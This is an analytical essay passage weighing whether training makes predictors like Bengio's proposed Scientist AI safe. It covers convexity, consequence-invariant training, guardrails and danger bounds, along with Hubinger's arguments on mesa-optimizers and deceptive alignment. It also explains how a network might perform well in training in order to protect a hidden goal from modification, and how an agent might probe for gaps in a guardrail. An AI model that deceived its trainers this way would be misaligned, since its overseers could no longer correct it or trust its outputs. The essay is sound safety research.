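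A more general limitation is that, in the words of Bengio and his co-authors, "the learned neural network will not be a global optimum". Training has to find the theories that deserve weight, which they compare to a visually impaired person trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. In the example above, if training never finds the theory that predicts harm, the system outputs 1 per cent instead of 45.5, and its output may not reveal the omission. They would start the search from all existing scientific theories, which helps only if somebody has already proposed the missing theory. For smaller errors, they would estimate confidence intervals and set stricter safety thresholds.

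### What convexity adds

In their 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues turn the uniqueness argument into a formal condition on output space, Requirement 3.34. The training objective J must be zero for the posterior and positive for every other predictor, and any sequence of predictors whose J approaches zero must approach the posterior on each query. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio likewise described an objective that is "globally minimised by the Bayesian predictor".

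The requirement does not mention convexity, and it allows local minima even in output space. For example, suppose the posterior probability for a single question is 0.8 and the objective is

J(q) = (q − 0.8)² [(q − 0.2)² + 0.01].

This function is zero at q = 0.8 and positive everywhere else, as required. It also has a local minimum near q = 0.22, where its value is 0.0035, and it rises to about 0.009 before falling to zero at 0.8. An optimizer that started at 0.1 and took small steps would stop near 0.22, even though it adjusts q directly.

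With log loss, every wrong answer has better answers right next to it, so none is a local minimum. Suppose the posterior probability of some harm is 0.2 and a predictor with an aim of its own reports 0.05 to get an action approved. Its expected loss on this question is 0.140 nats higher than if it had reported 0.2. Moving the answer a tenth of the way towards the posterior, to 0.065, reduces this excess to 0.100 nats.

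Average log loss is also a sum over questions, whereas pursuing an aim usually requires many answers that fit together. Concealing a danger might take a hundred consistent false answers, and the plan might fail if one of them were missing. In a game, a set of coordinated moves can be a local optimum because changing any single move makes the result worse. Under log loss, correcting any one of the hundred answers lowers the loss, whatever the other ninety-nine are. Output space therefore contains no separate optimum where a predictor benefits from pursuing an aim consistently. This is the most that convexity can contribute to Bengio's case, and it holds only where training can correct each answer separately, which a network's shared weights may prevent.

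### Keeping the truth fixed

Log loss is convex only if the predictor's answers do not change the truth. In an example from the 2026 paper, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the released probability of an upward step becomes the actual probability, as long as it lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Any released probability in this range is therefore correct.

If training scored the predictor on what happened after each release, its expected log loss would be the entropy of its own forecast, which is 0.693 nats at 0.5 and 0.562 at both 0.25 and 0.75. The loss would have two optima with a peak between them, and the predictor could improve its score by making the number's movements more predictable. Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that systems that maximize their long-term accuracy could use this strategy.

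To prevent it, the 2026 paper requires consequence-invariant training. The objective, the update rule and the choice between saved versions must not reward, penalize or select a predictor because of the effects its answers would have. Training may still teach it to forecast those effects, since the objective then scores only its agreement with the posterior. In a formal version of the requirement, training must treat a predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike for every reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in future coin tosses. Bengio and colleagues prove that such reshuffling leaves the posterior unchanged. In the example, a predictor with the same symmetry cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. It could still steer towards 0, which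 is its own mirror image, so the symmetry does not rule out every aim.

A fixed target also doesn't determine which answer to release. The predictor can estimate how likely an upward step is if the system releases 0.3, and the one correct answer is 0.3. But 0.5 and 0.7 would be equally correct if the system released them instead. In the 2026 paper, the scaffold, which is the program code around the predictor, makes this choice and must use explicit and audited criteria, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. Several equally correct answers, which the proposal in the 2025 paper was meant to avoid, are therefore still possible, but people can inspect the code that chooses between them.

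### From the optimum to a trained predictor

Requirement 3.34 specifies where the objective is lowest, but it does not imply that training reaches that point. Bengio and colleagues assume this separately, in assumption 4.13. It requires that, as training continues, the share of deployment questions on which the predictor misses the posterior by more than some margin goes to zero, while the margin also shrinks to zero. They use this to derive what they call epistemic caution, which means that confident answers become vanishingly rare where the posterior is not confident.

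Convergence to the single optimum in output space must be assumed separately. For example, when a network's logit is θ³ − 3θ, gradient descent from some starting points never reaches that optimum.

The safety argument also needs a definition of danger. Designers first specify a harmful event H. Before releasing a prediction, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of H (the logarithm of the probability that H happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). The guardrail withholds the prediction if the estimated increase reaches a set threshold. A predictor is dangerous if, even with this guardrail, its whole deployment raises the log-odds of H, as calculated from the posterior, by more than a second threshold, A_safe, compared with never answering. If A_safe is 0.69, for example, a predictor that is not dangerous can at most double the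 odds of H.

Appendix A of the paper shows that, in the limit of unlimited training, if the predictor converges to the posterior, its guarded version converges to the guarded posterior. If the guarded posterior is within A_safe, the trained system's risk ends up within A_safe too.

Both conditions are assumptions. A guardrail does not guarantee the second, because many acceptable releases can add up. A hundred releases that each raise the log-odds by 0.01 could together raise them by 1. The result also needs some margin around the guardrail's threshold. If the increase from a release is exactly at the threshold under the posterior, the guardrail withholds the release, but an arbitrarily small prediction error in the wrong direction would let it through.

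The limit result comes closest to the original uniqueness argument, but it does not establish how much training is enough. A predictor that would eventually become safe with more training could be dangerous when its developers stop training and deploy it. Bengio and his co-authors ask whether training could pass through dangerous predictors with positive loss on its way to the optimum. Uniqueness does not rule this out, so they turn to an argument about how common dangerous predictors are.

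### Theorem 5.26

The theorem bounds the probability that a predictor is dangerous at any given step of training. It first sorts all possible predictors into loss bands, which are narrow, equal-width intervals of training loss. Predictors in the same band disagree with the posterior by roughly the same total amount.

At random initialization, some share of the predictors in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest such share. Training can change these shares, because it may favour some predictors over others with the same loss. Requirement 5.23 is that training multiplies the dangerous share of any band by at most a fixed, finite factor C_bad. Training must also never produce a kind of predictor that had no chance of appearing at initialization.

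The proof splits the probability of a dangerous predictor by band:

P(dangerous) = Σ P(band) × P(dangerous | band).

By Requirement 5.23, each conditional probability on the right is at most C_bad times its value at initialization, which is at most R_shell. The probabilities of the bands sum to 1, so

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Here is an example with three bands, invented numbers and C_bad = 10:

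| Loss band | Dangerous per million at initialization | Most per million after training | Chance that the trained predictor is in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 40 | 1% |
| Middle | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Low | 1 | 10 | 90% |

R_shell is 4 in a million, so the theorem's bound is 40 in a million. Weighting the bands by where training ends gives a tighter bound of about 11 in a million, but the looser bound holds however training distributes predictors between bands, and so it holds at every step.

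Bengio and colleagues accurately call the theorem "algebraic once Req. 5.23 is granted". Its premise limits how much training can raise the dangerous share within each band, and its conclusion adds up the bands. A finite C_bad is not reassuring in itself. If R_shell is 4 in a million, a C_bad of 250,000 gives a bound of 1, which rules nothing out. The bound is therefore useful only if both quantities are small, and Bengio and colleagues support this with plausibility arguments and further assumptions, not measurements.

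The proof uses the loss only to sort predictors into groups and does not rely on uniqueness or convexity. The same calculation would work if the groups were based on the size of the weights, with R_shell and C_bad redefined to match. Requirement 3.34 matters for whether R_shell is likely to be small. Since the loss measures disagreement with the posterior, predictors in the same group are about equally wrong overall, and a dangerous one must be wrong in a particular pattern. The argument therefore covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and not honest mistakes that happen to cause harm.

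In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research programme, Bengio (2025) uses an analogy with the board game Go to explain why dangerous predictors should be rare. He estimates that about one move in a hundred is good, and that a player has to find a good one about a hundred times to beat a reasonable opponent. A random player therefore wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio expects predictors that bias their answers to achieve a difficult goal to be exponentially rare in the same way.

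But rarity among random predictors does not show that trained ones will be safe. Winning Go programs are also extremely rare among random programs, and training finds them because it rewards winning. Accurate predictors are rare among random networks too. The analogy therefore supports Bengio's conclusion only if training gives no signal in favour of dangerous predictors. In the talk, he sets two conditions for this. The system must have no two-way interaction with the world during training, and training must not reward it for interactions that it merely anticipates.

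The analogy also treats each move as a separate draw. In a network, one process in the shared weights could change thousands of answers together, so multiplying a small probability for each answer could greatly understate the chance of a coordinated pattern. The theorem avoids this problem because it doesn't assume independence and R_shell counts whole predictors, but this also means that a calculation like the one for Go cannot give the value of R_shell.

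### Objections and replies

In a 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues warned that training could produce an inner optimizer whose goal differs from the training objective. Bengio and colleagues reply that at the exact optimum such a process could not change any answer in the query family. Before the optimum, its false answers would count towards R_shell and C_bad, just as ordinary errors do, so the theorem does not require distinguishing an inner optimizer from a simple mistake. The strength of the reply therefore depends on the evidence that both quantities are small.

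Another objection is that the target itself may be unsafe. The 2025 paper credits Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with the concern that the posterior could give weight to theories that explain the data but also contain hidden goals. A unique optimum would then offer no protection, because more training would bring the predictor closer to a bad target. Bengio and colleagues reply that a theory's prior probability falls exponentially with its length. For example, ten extra bits of instructions for an agent reduce the prior by a factor of 1,024. They add that a hidden agenda would probably make the theory's predictions worse, though they call for more research on this threat.

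Their reply works best when the agent is added to a theory that already explains the data without it. But agents can also be consequences of a short theory, as humans are of the laws of physics, and these agents add no bits to its length. The 2026 paper gives a further answer that covers this case better, which is that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent, just as a historian can describe a liar without lying. If a theory with such an agent dominated the posterior, the system's explanations should reveal the agent. The posterior should also assign a high probability to the harms the agent would cause, which would make the guardrail more likely to withhold answers.

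In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to get a model to report what it knows when its answers need not reflect this. Bengio says that his proposal does not solve the problem, but he makes a weaker claim. Suppose the predictor's answers are sorted into true, false and unknown, depending on how close each probability is to 1 or 0. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, the predictor might still answer "unknown" to something it knows, but its confident answers would be trustworthy. Because future harm is rarely certain either way, he would ask whether the posterior probability of harm lies in a certain range, such as 0.90 to 0.95. That question has a definite answer, and if the system cannot give it with confidence, the safe course is to refuse the action.

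This guarantee also holds only in the limit. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio says neural networks are "never going to be perfect", and that a capable agent could search for actions that a guardrail wrongly approves, much as people search for prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. Part of his answer is to have the predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject questions it can't answer reliably. But if a network also makes those estimates, the agent can search for cases where they are wrong too.

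## The case that the path of training can decide a predictor's motives

Bengio's argument starts from the predictor that minimizes the training objective, while the opposing argument starts from how training searches for that predictor. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, given the current values of the other weights, without comparing finished predictors. A mechanism that helps early therefore grows stronger, and later mechanisms form around it. A better mechanism may never form if it needs several parts and none of them improves the predictions on its own. If one of the early mechanisms is an aim, the network could keep it to the end of training, even though better predictions are possible without it.

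The disagreement is about predictors with different motives. Some base their answers only on the evidence, while others also shape their answers to have certain effects. If the path of training decides which kind results, two runs with the same data and objective could produce predictors with different motives.

### Inner optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on the system's algorithm and not its results, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in without running a search. Training is an optimizer, and a network that becomes one through training is an inner optimizer, or "mesa-optimizer" in the paper's terms. Developers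 never write down the inner optimizer's objective, which is whatever happened to produce good performance.

They use a toy model to explain why training might produce such a network. Training has P units of optimization power to spend on N kinds of task, each of which needs a different policy. Building an internal search of strength x costs f(x) units. Training spreads the rest over all the tasks, while the search works at full strength on each, so every task receives

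(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P = 100 and f(x) = x². With two kinds of task, the best x is 1, and each task gets 50.5 units instead of the 50 it would get without a search. With ten kinds, the best x is 5, and each task gets 12.5 units instead of 10. More varied tasks therefore favour internal search. The model has no term for the search's objective, so it supports the claim that inner optimizers exist much better than the claim that their objectives are dangerous.

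Another of their reasons is that people often optimize, so predicting human text may require machinery that can reason about optimization. A network with such machinery could also use it to choose its own outputs.

By contrast, Hubinger and colleagues think that a tabular model, which learns the answer to every input independently, will never be an inner optimizer. Training directly in output space also adjusts each answer independently. Convexity guarantees steady improvement there, but no shared process exists to carry an aim from one answer to the next. A neural network uses the same weights for every input, which makes such a process possible but removes the guarantee.

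An inner optimizer's objective can differ from the training objective if the two agree on the training data. If every door in a set of training mazes is red, an agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things perform equally well. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to find such proxies first. Training can only reach a mechanism along a path on which performance improves more or less steadily, and pursuing a proxy usually requires fewer interdependent parts than pursuing the real objective.

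More varied training would normally expose a bad proxy and correct it. They worry about one exception, deceptive alignment, in which the network performs well to keep training from changing its objective. In their example, an agent crosses a small grid five times, and training can modify it only after each of the first two crossings. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B on the first crossing, training changes its objective, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two crossings and B on the rest, it reaches B three times.

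This requires a system that has an objective extending beyond the next weight update, models what training selects for, and expects the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues treat whether these conditions are possible and whether they are likely as separate questions, and call their analysis speculative.

### If early mechanisms decide the outcome

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) considers the question separately for high and low path dependence because researchers did not know which described neural networks better. In both cases he assumes training so varied and demanding that a network can do well only if it fully understands what the developers want.

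Three kinds of network would then behave identically in training. One has the developers' objective built into it. He calls the second kind corrigibly aligned, meaning that it contains a pointer to the place in its knowledge of the world where that objective is described. The third is deceptively aligned. If path dependence is high, he expects training to lead to the deceptive kind as follows:

| Step | What it assumes |
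|---|---|
| The network acquires proxies and some knowledge of the world | Rough proxies are easier to learn than the real objective |
| It learns how its training works before its proxies are accurate | Refining proxies brings diminishing returns, and knowledge of training improves performance |
| Gradient descent turns the proxies into long-term goals | The change is short, and the network can already work out that good performance protects those goals |
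| Further updates leave the goals alone | All long-term goals now lead to the same behaviour in training |

By the third step, the network contains a better description of the training objective than its proxies provide, so any change that connects this knowledge to its outputs lowers the loss. A pointer to the objective would make this connection, but it has to be exactly right. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which fails if that thing is a human. A long-term goal would also make the connection, but it does not have to be precise, because planning from any long-term goal leads to the same training behaviour.

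That step also seems to be the weakest in the argument. Gradient descent needs small changes that help, but the benefit arrives only once a goal extends past the end of training, so a goal that looks slightly further ahead than before may bring none. Hubinger describes how a pointer could gradually replace proxies as a new circuit gains influence over the outputs, but he treats the change to long-term goals as a single modification with an immediate reward. The need for a gradual path is supposed to explain why an aim is hard to remove, but it could also make an aim hard to acquire.

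### If all paths lead to the same place

With low path dependence, similar training runs end in essentially the same solution whatever happened early on. Hubinger then asks which algorithm training would produce, and considers two biases, one toward algorithms that take little information to specify and one toward algorithms that need little computation to run.

Hubinger divides a network into a model of the world, a procedure for optimizing and an objective. All three kinds of network need the first two, so they differ mainly in the objective. An aligned network must store the developers' objective or a pointer to it, which takes more information the more complicated that objective is. A deceptive network can store the simplest long-term goal available and work out the rest whenever it runs. Working out the rest takes extra steps, so a preference for speed would favour the aligned network,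 but Hubinger thinks a strong preference for speed would make networks generalize badly.

It is unclear how much information deception saves. To behave well in training, the deceptive network must still identify the training objective within its knowledge of the world, and the weights must contain whatever lets it do so. Hubinger answers that the network can do this using general planning ability, which every capable network already has. If so, the saving depends on how easily planning from an arbitrary goal leads to the right part of the network's knowledge, which nobody has measured.

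Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence and concluded that deception was the more likely outcome whether path dependence was high or low. Only high path dependence supports the claim that the path of training decides a predictor's motives. If path dependence is low, training's inductive biases decide them, and every run ends with the same motives, good or bad. Showing that training has little path dependence would therefore not show that it is safe.

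Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases*, break path dependence into eight claims and say they have no proof that these go together. For instance, almost every random seed could lead to the same predictor, while a brief change to the training procedure leads to a different one.

Hebbar and Hubinger use diagrams to show when an aim formed early in training would last. In one, feature A helps feature C to form, feature B helps feature D, and C and D exclude each other, so whichever of A and B forms first determines whether the network ends up with C or D. In another, a later feature E destroys both C and D, so the early difference disappears, along with any safety property that depended on it. Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about which picture is right. They also see an advantage in high path dependence, because developers could inspect a network halfway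 through training, while it is still simple, and expect what they find or correct to last.

### Networks trained only to predict

The argument so far mostly concerns systems trained to carry out tasks. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask what a language model trained only to predict text might be doing internally. Their candidates include a predictive model of the world, an agent that minimizes its own log loss, and a deceptive agent trying to gain power. They still believe prediction is the easiest case they know of for making a network's own objective match the training objective.

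Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues call the case for deceptive alignment "substantially weaker" for predictors than in the original talk, mainly because both of Hubinger's stories need a complicated training objective. Once a network has a good model of the world, adding the instruction to predict the next token takes very little information. The network's proxies can therefore become accurate before any gap opens, and a simple long-term goal would save little or no information. They add that knowing about one's own training helps less in predicting text than in acting, and that the objective scores each prediction on its own, so nothing directly rewards planning ahead.

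They make some large qualifications. A predictor must also represent how the world produced its data, such as which websites somebody collected and when, and extend this to unusual situations. That adds to the information an aligned predictor needs, while a deceptive one could infer it at run time. Predicting people also requires the machinery for long-term planning, which gradient descent might repurpose. They consider this more likely when developers follow training on prediction with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people rate highly.

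Published probabilities mostly concern this further training. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a probability of about 25 per cent that a model will perform well in training substantially as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He assumes pre-training followed by RLHF on long, varied real-world tasks, and a model that is already coherently goal-directed and aware of its situation. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton puts the probability below 1 per cent by default and counts goal-directed behaviour among four foundational properties that deceptive alignment requires. The two figures differ partly because of what Carlsmith assumes, and neither is an estimate for a predictor trained only with log loss on fixed data.

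In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that ordinary pre-training could plausibly give a model aims. They think that a model learning to imitate human writing can also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, and that RLHF makes this worse by rewarding outputs for their effects on the people who judge them. They propose rewriting the training data so that a sentence claiming that a machine should resist being switched off becomes a record that a certain person made this claim on a certain date. The predictor then has to explain the claim, and repeating it is no longer the right answer to a question about the world. This removes one reason to adopt the drives found in the text, but the predictor still has to model people who have them, so it could still develop the machinery for planning.

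### When an aim costs accuracy

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues note that if a network nevertheless acquires a goal other than prediction partway through training, it must either sacrifice some performance or predict well merely as a means of remaining in training. Similarly, according to the 2019 paper, a network that pursues both its own objective and the training objective would probably remain under pressure to change, but the objective of a network that cooperates fully with training may "crystallize". The loss acts on these two networks differently, and non-convexity matters only for the one that gives up accuracy.

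The predictor that reports a 0.05 probability of harm instead of 0.2 has an excess loss of 0.140 nats. Whether training can reach the better answers nearby depends on the predictor's weights.

Removing the bias is easy if the network also contains a second mechanism that gives the right answer, and a weight that controls how the two are mixed. Let t be the second mechanism's share of the logit. Log loss is convex in the logits, so the excess loss is at most 1 − t times its original value. At t = 0.5, the network's prediction is 0.103 and the excess is 0.041 nats. The same bound holds for the total excess loss over a thousand questions, provided the second mechanism is right about all of them. Gradient descent therefore has a downhill path to t = 1, however well the biased answers fit together as a plan.

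An aim that makes a predictor less accurate can resist training only if no small change to the weights would lower the loss. Training can then stall with some errors remaining, because they cancel when the Jacobian combines them into a gradient. For example, the mechanism that biases a hundred answers might also produce many correct ones. Weakening it slightly would improve the hundred and worsen the others, and the effects on the loss could cancel. An unbiased replacement might need five parts that are useless separately, so that no small change toward it would lower the loss.

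Hubinger and colleagues raise this possibility in the 2019 paper. Deception takes computation that an aligned network could use for its task, so it may not be the best solution, but it "might be a local optimum" with no clear way out. They give no example of a network in this position. Random disturbances during training can push the weights off a saddle point, so for deception to persist, the weights must be at a true local minimum or in a region so flat that training ends before they have moved far.

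### When an aim costs nothing

The loss does not favor or penalize an aim that leaves every trained answer unchanged, and would not even if it were convex in the weights. For example, suppose a logistic regression has the logit w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, x₁ and x₂ both equal 1 in every training example, and the true probability of yes is 0.8. The loss is convex in the two weights but depends only on their sum, and is lowest when that sum is ln 4, or about 1.386. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes.

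Starting from (0, 0), training ends at (0.693, 0.693). Starting from (2, −2), it ends at about (2.693, −1.307). Both predictors give 0.8 on the training data and have the lowest possible loss. On a new question with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first gives 0.667 and the second 0.937. The result on the new question depends on the starting point, even though there are no bad local minima, because the two inputs never differ in the training data.

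An aim could lie along such a flat direction in two ways. It might be dormant in training, affecting only answers to questions outside it. Or it might be active in training but lead to accurate answers, as in deceptive alignment, so that replacing one long-term goal with another would not change the loss. In the second case, training leaves only the content of the goal undetermined. Training still shapes the reasoning that leads from the goal to accurate answers, and if that reasoning goes wrong on a training question, the aim makes the predictor less accurate.

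Other parts of training can change the weights where the loss does not. Even a small penalty on the squares of the weights makes both runs in the example end with equal weights. Hubinger says that no further updates affect a crystallized goal, except those from such regularization, and the 2019 paper also allows for random drift. Neither regularization nor drift particularly tends to remove a dangerous goal, although penalties may favour networks without unnecessary machinery.

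Bengio and colleagues start from the same absence of pressure but argue that under consequence-invariant training, any link between what training favours and what is dangerous can only be accidental. Hubinger has to explain why a model would acquire an aim before the pressure disappears. For deceptive alignment, his explanation is that a long-term goal improves performance. If an aim doesn't improve performance at any stage of training, his argument gives no reason to expect it.

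### From a stalled search to a motive

Non-convexity alone cannot provide that reason. The definition of a local minimum refers only to weights and loss. For example, the one-weight network described earlier can get stuck at a probability of 0.881 when the correct probability is 0.953. If this were the probability that a drug is dangerous, the network would permanently understate the danger, as a predictor trying to hide it might. But the network has a single weight and no representation of drugs, patients or the effects of its answers. With a target logit of −3, the same network can get stuck at 0.119 when the correct probability is 0.047, and would then overstate the danger.

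The predictors at the other bad minima constructed earlier, in Safran and Shamir's networks and in the model with three Gaussian centres, are also merely inaccurate. For a predictor to have an aim, its errors on many questions would have to be biased in the same direction because of what its answers would cause.

More recent evidence on trained networks supports a similar distinction. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what sequence-prediction models had learned by adapting them to small synthetic datasets generated from a known world model. Models that excelled at their training tasks often failed to extrapolate as that world model would suggest. A model can therefore predict well without having learned the mechanism one would hope for, as the argument from path dependence requires. However, this result concerns missing structure, such as a law of physics, rather than motives.

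The argument from stalling to motives also requires that aims be common among the mechanisms that training builds early and cannot easily remove, or at least more common there than among other predictors with the same loss. An aim that reduces accuracy must have lowered the loss when it first appeared, and so much of the network must have come to depend on it that removing it gradually would now raise the loss. Aims in systems rewarded for outcomes can plausibly meet the first condition, since pursuing an outcome improves the system's score. A predictor trained on fixed data gets no credit for what its answers cause, so an aim would most likely develop from its models of people. The machinery that represents people's aims would have to start determining the network's own answers, and this would have to improve its predictions of text that already exists.

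Hebbar and Hubinger describe a pattern that could test part of this. If networks fall into separate stable groups, a small disturbance in the middle of training should fade, while a large enough one should move a network into another group for good. Finding this pattern would show that the path matters. It would be evidence about motives only if the groups differed in whether the expected effects of giving an answer influence which answer a network gives, and not just in accuracy.

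## The case that large networks train almost as if the problem were convex

The argument from path dependence works only if mechanisms learned early in training can prevent the network from learning better ones. If large networks nearly always reached the lowest loss available to them, early mechanisms could protect only aims that don't reduce accuracy. Several theorems and experiments suggest that large networks come close to doing this, although each theorem describes a network unlike those used in practice.

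### Every hidden unit at once

Yoshua Bengio worked on this question two decades before he proposed Scientist AI. *Convex Neural Networks* (2005), by Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues, considers a network with one hidden layer and output Σ wᵢhᵢ(x), where each hᵢ is a hidden unit with its own input weights and wᵢ is that unit's output weight. The loss is non-convex when training changes both the input and output weights.

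If a network already contained every possible hidden unit, training would only have to choose the output weights. The network's output is linear in these weights, so log loss is convex in them, and it stays convex after adding a convex penalty on their size. Unlimited width also makes the set of expressible functions convex. A network with 2m hidden units can output the average of two networks with m units each by including all their units at half the output weight, but a network with only m units often cannot.

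The solution can have a finite number of hidden units. A penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute output weights drives most of those weights to exactly zero. For the hinge loss, another convex loss for yes-or-no questions, the paper proves that n training examples require at most n + 1 hidden units.

An algorithm can therefore build the network one unit at a time. At each step it looks for the unit whose outputs correlate best with the remaining errors, adds it, and optimizes all the output weights again. If the best unit's correlation is smaller than the penalty, no additional unit could improve the network, and because the problem is convex, the network is then a global optimum.

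Finding the best unit is difficult. For units that output only −1 or 1, it is NP-hard as the number of inputs grows, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Bengio and colleagues found that an approximate search on a toy dataset could end far from the optimum. The search came close when they also adjusted the input weights by ordinary gradient descent, the non-convex step the construction was meant to avoid. Scientist AI's search for theories has a similar problem.

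### Neurons as particles

Gradient descent can only adjust the hidden units a network already has. In *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, Chizat and Bach (2018) study when this is enough to reach a global minimum. They treat each hidden unit as a particle whose position is given by its weights, and describe the network by the distribution of its particles. The network's output is an average over this distribution, so squared error and log loss are both convex functions of the distribution.

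Convexity in the distribution does not by itself guarantee that gradient descent reaches the global minimum, because gradient descent doesn't follow a straight line between distributions. Along a straight line, particles would fade out in one place and fade in at another, but gradient descent can only move them through the space between.

Let g(u) be the rate at which the loss changes when one adds a small amount of unit u. At a global optimum, g is zero for every unit present and not negative for any other. Gradient descent can stop under the weaker condition that g has zero slope at every unit present. The network may then lack a unit that would lower the loss, while no existing unit moves towards it.

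Two conditions close this gap. First, a unit's contribution must scale with its weights. In a ReLU network, doubling both the input and output weights of a unit multiplies its contribution by four, so a unit that points in a useful direction can lower the loss by growing. Second, the starting weights must cover every direction. Training preserves this coverage, so some unit always points in a useful direction and can grow until the network leaves the neighbourhood of the bad stopping point. Chizat and Bach prove that, under these conditions, if the distribution of the units' weights converges, it converges to a global optimum.

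The result applies to networks with one hidden layer of infinitely many units, trained with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It gives no rate, so it doesn't show how many units or how much time a given accuracy requires. It also assumes that training converges, though the two authors regard a failure to converge as unexpected. For ReLU networks, they have to alter the network slightly to make the loss smooth enough.

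Their experiments suggest that far fewer units can be enough. When a ReLU network with 4 neurons generated the targets, training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and 100. A modest surplus of units was enough on several synthetic problems. Fixing the units on a grid and training only the output weights makes the problem convex, but the number of units needed grew exponentially with the input dimension.

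To cover language models, the theory has to handle depth and the transformer, the architecture most of them use. *Global Convergence in Training Large-Scale Transformers* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lets both width and depth go to infinity and shows that gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches a global minimum if the penalty on large weights is small enough. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) analyses a noisy version of training and proves global convergence only for a single layer. For deep transformers it proves local convergence, which requires starting near a solution, and it calls the gap between local and global convergence one of the central open questions. The two papers do not contradict each other, because they take different limits and study different training dynamics. Neither result covers a transformer of finite size.

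### The neural tangent kernel

Another approach follows the network's outputs instead of its weights. Let z list the logits on all the training questions. As before, e is the gradient of the loss with respect to z, and J is the matrix of rates at which the logits change with the weights. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rate −Jᵀe. The logits then change at the rate

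dz/dt = −JJᵀe = −Ke.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave K = JJᵀ the name in their title. Each entry of K measures how much a step that raises one logit also raises another. By the chain rule, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = −eᵀKe.

This rate is never positive. If K is positive definite, meaning eᵀKe > 0 for every nonzero e, the loss keeps falling until e is zero. For a convex loss, this happens only at the optimum.

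The one-weight network with logit θ³ − 3θ shows what can go wrong. Its kernel, (3θ² − 3)², is 81 at θ = 2 but zero at the bad minimum θ = −1, so the error there does not change the logit.

Being positive at every moment is not quite enough, because K could shrink so quickly that the loss levels off above its minimum. A constant K excludes this. Suppose z* is the optimal list of logits, and define

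V = ½(z − z*)ᵀK⁻¹(z − z*).

Substituting dz/dt = −Ke gives dV/dt = −(z − z*)·e. Because the loss is convex, (z − z*)·e is at least as large as the excess loss, so V falls at a rate at least equal to the excess loss. V starts at V(0) and cannot go below zero, so the integral of the excess loss over time is at most V(0). Since the excess loss never increases, after time t it is at most V(0)/t.

The excess on the training questions therefore goes to zero. If the smallest eigenvalue of K is smaller, V(0) can be larger and the guaranteed convergence is slower. If some answers are certain, z* lies at infinity, but replacing it with a finite point of nearly minimal loss gives the same conclusion.

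Width keeps K nearly constant during training. With m pairs of weights instead of one, the earlier two-weight network has logit z = Σ aᵢbᵢ/√m and kernel K = Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)/m, which starts at about 2 if the weights are drawn from a standard Gaussian. Training leaves K² − 4z²/m unchanged. With m = 10,000, moving the logit from 0 to its target of 1.386 raises K only from 2 to 2.0002, and a typical weight changes by about 0.007. With a single pair that starts at (0.1, 0.1), K rises from 0.02 to 2.77. The wide network still has a saddle where all its weights are zero, but its weights start far from that saddle and hardly move.

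Jacot and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for fully connected networks of any depth. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at initialization approaches a fixed limit and stays there during training. The limit is positive definite if the network has a hidden layer, the activation function is not a polynomial and the inputs lie on a sphere. The theorem covers training up to a time T, as long as the errors accumulated by then stay bounded. Jacot and colleagues verify this condition for squared error. With log loss, the condition holds for any finite T because no predicted probability can be wrong by more than 1.

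The order of the limits matters, however, because the theorem holds for each fixed T as the width grows, whereas reaching the minimum may take infinitely long. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) likewise states the result only up to a bound on the training time.

### Where real networks leave the theory

According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), kernel theory is among the most successful tools for analysing how networks train. But its guarantees require extremely wide networks. Ding, Li and Sun (2019) note in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* that the proofs then available for finite networks needed the number of neurons to grow at least as fast as the sixth power of the number of examples. For a thousand examples, that is 10¹⁸ neurons, up to a constant factor.

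Language models also have too few weights for the kernel JJᵀ to be positive definite on their training data, because its rank cannot exceed the number of weights. A model with one billion weights and 20 billion distinct predictions to learn has a singular kernel, so some combinations of errors produce no gradient. If J were constant, the loss would still be convex in the weights and would fall to the lowest value that J allows, but that value could be well above the loss of the true distribution.

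The biggest difference is that practical networks develop new features during training, while networks in the kernel regime fit their data by combining random features. Hidden units in the kernel regime barely change, so they compute almost the same functions at the end of training as they did at random initialization. Ding and colleagues cite numerical evidence that practical training does not stay in this regime. The mean-field theory is more realistic because it allows features to change, but its guarantee is firmest for a single hidden layer.

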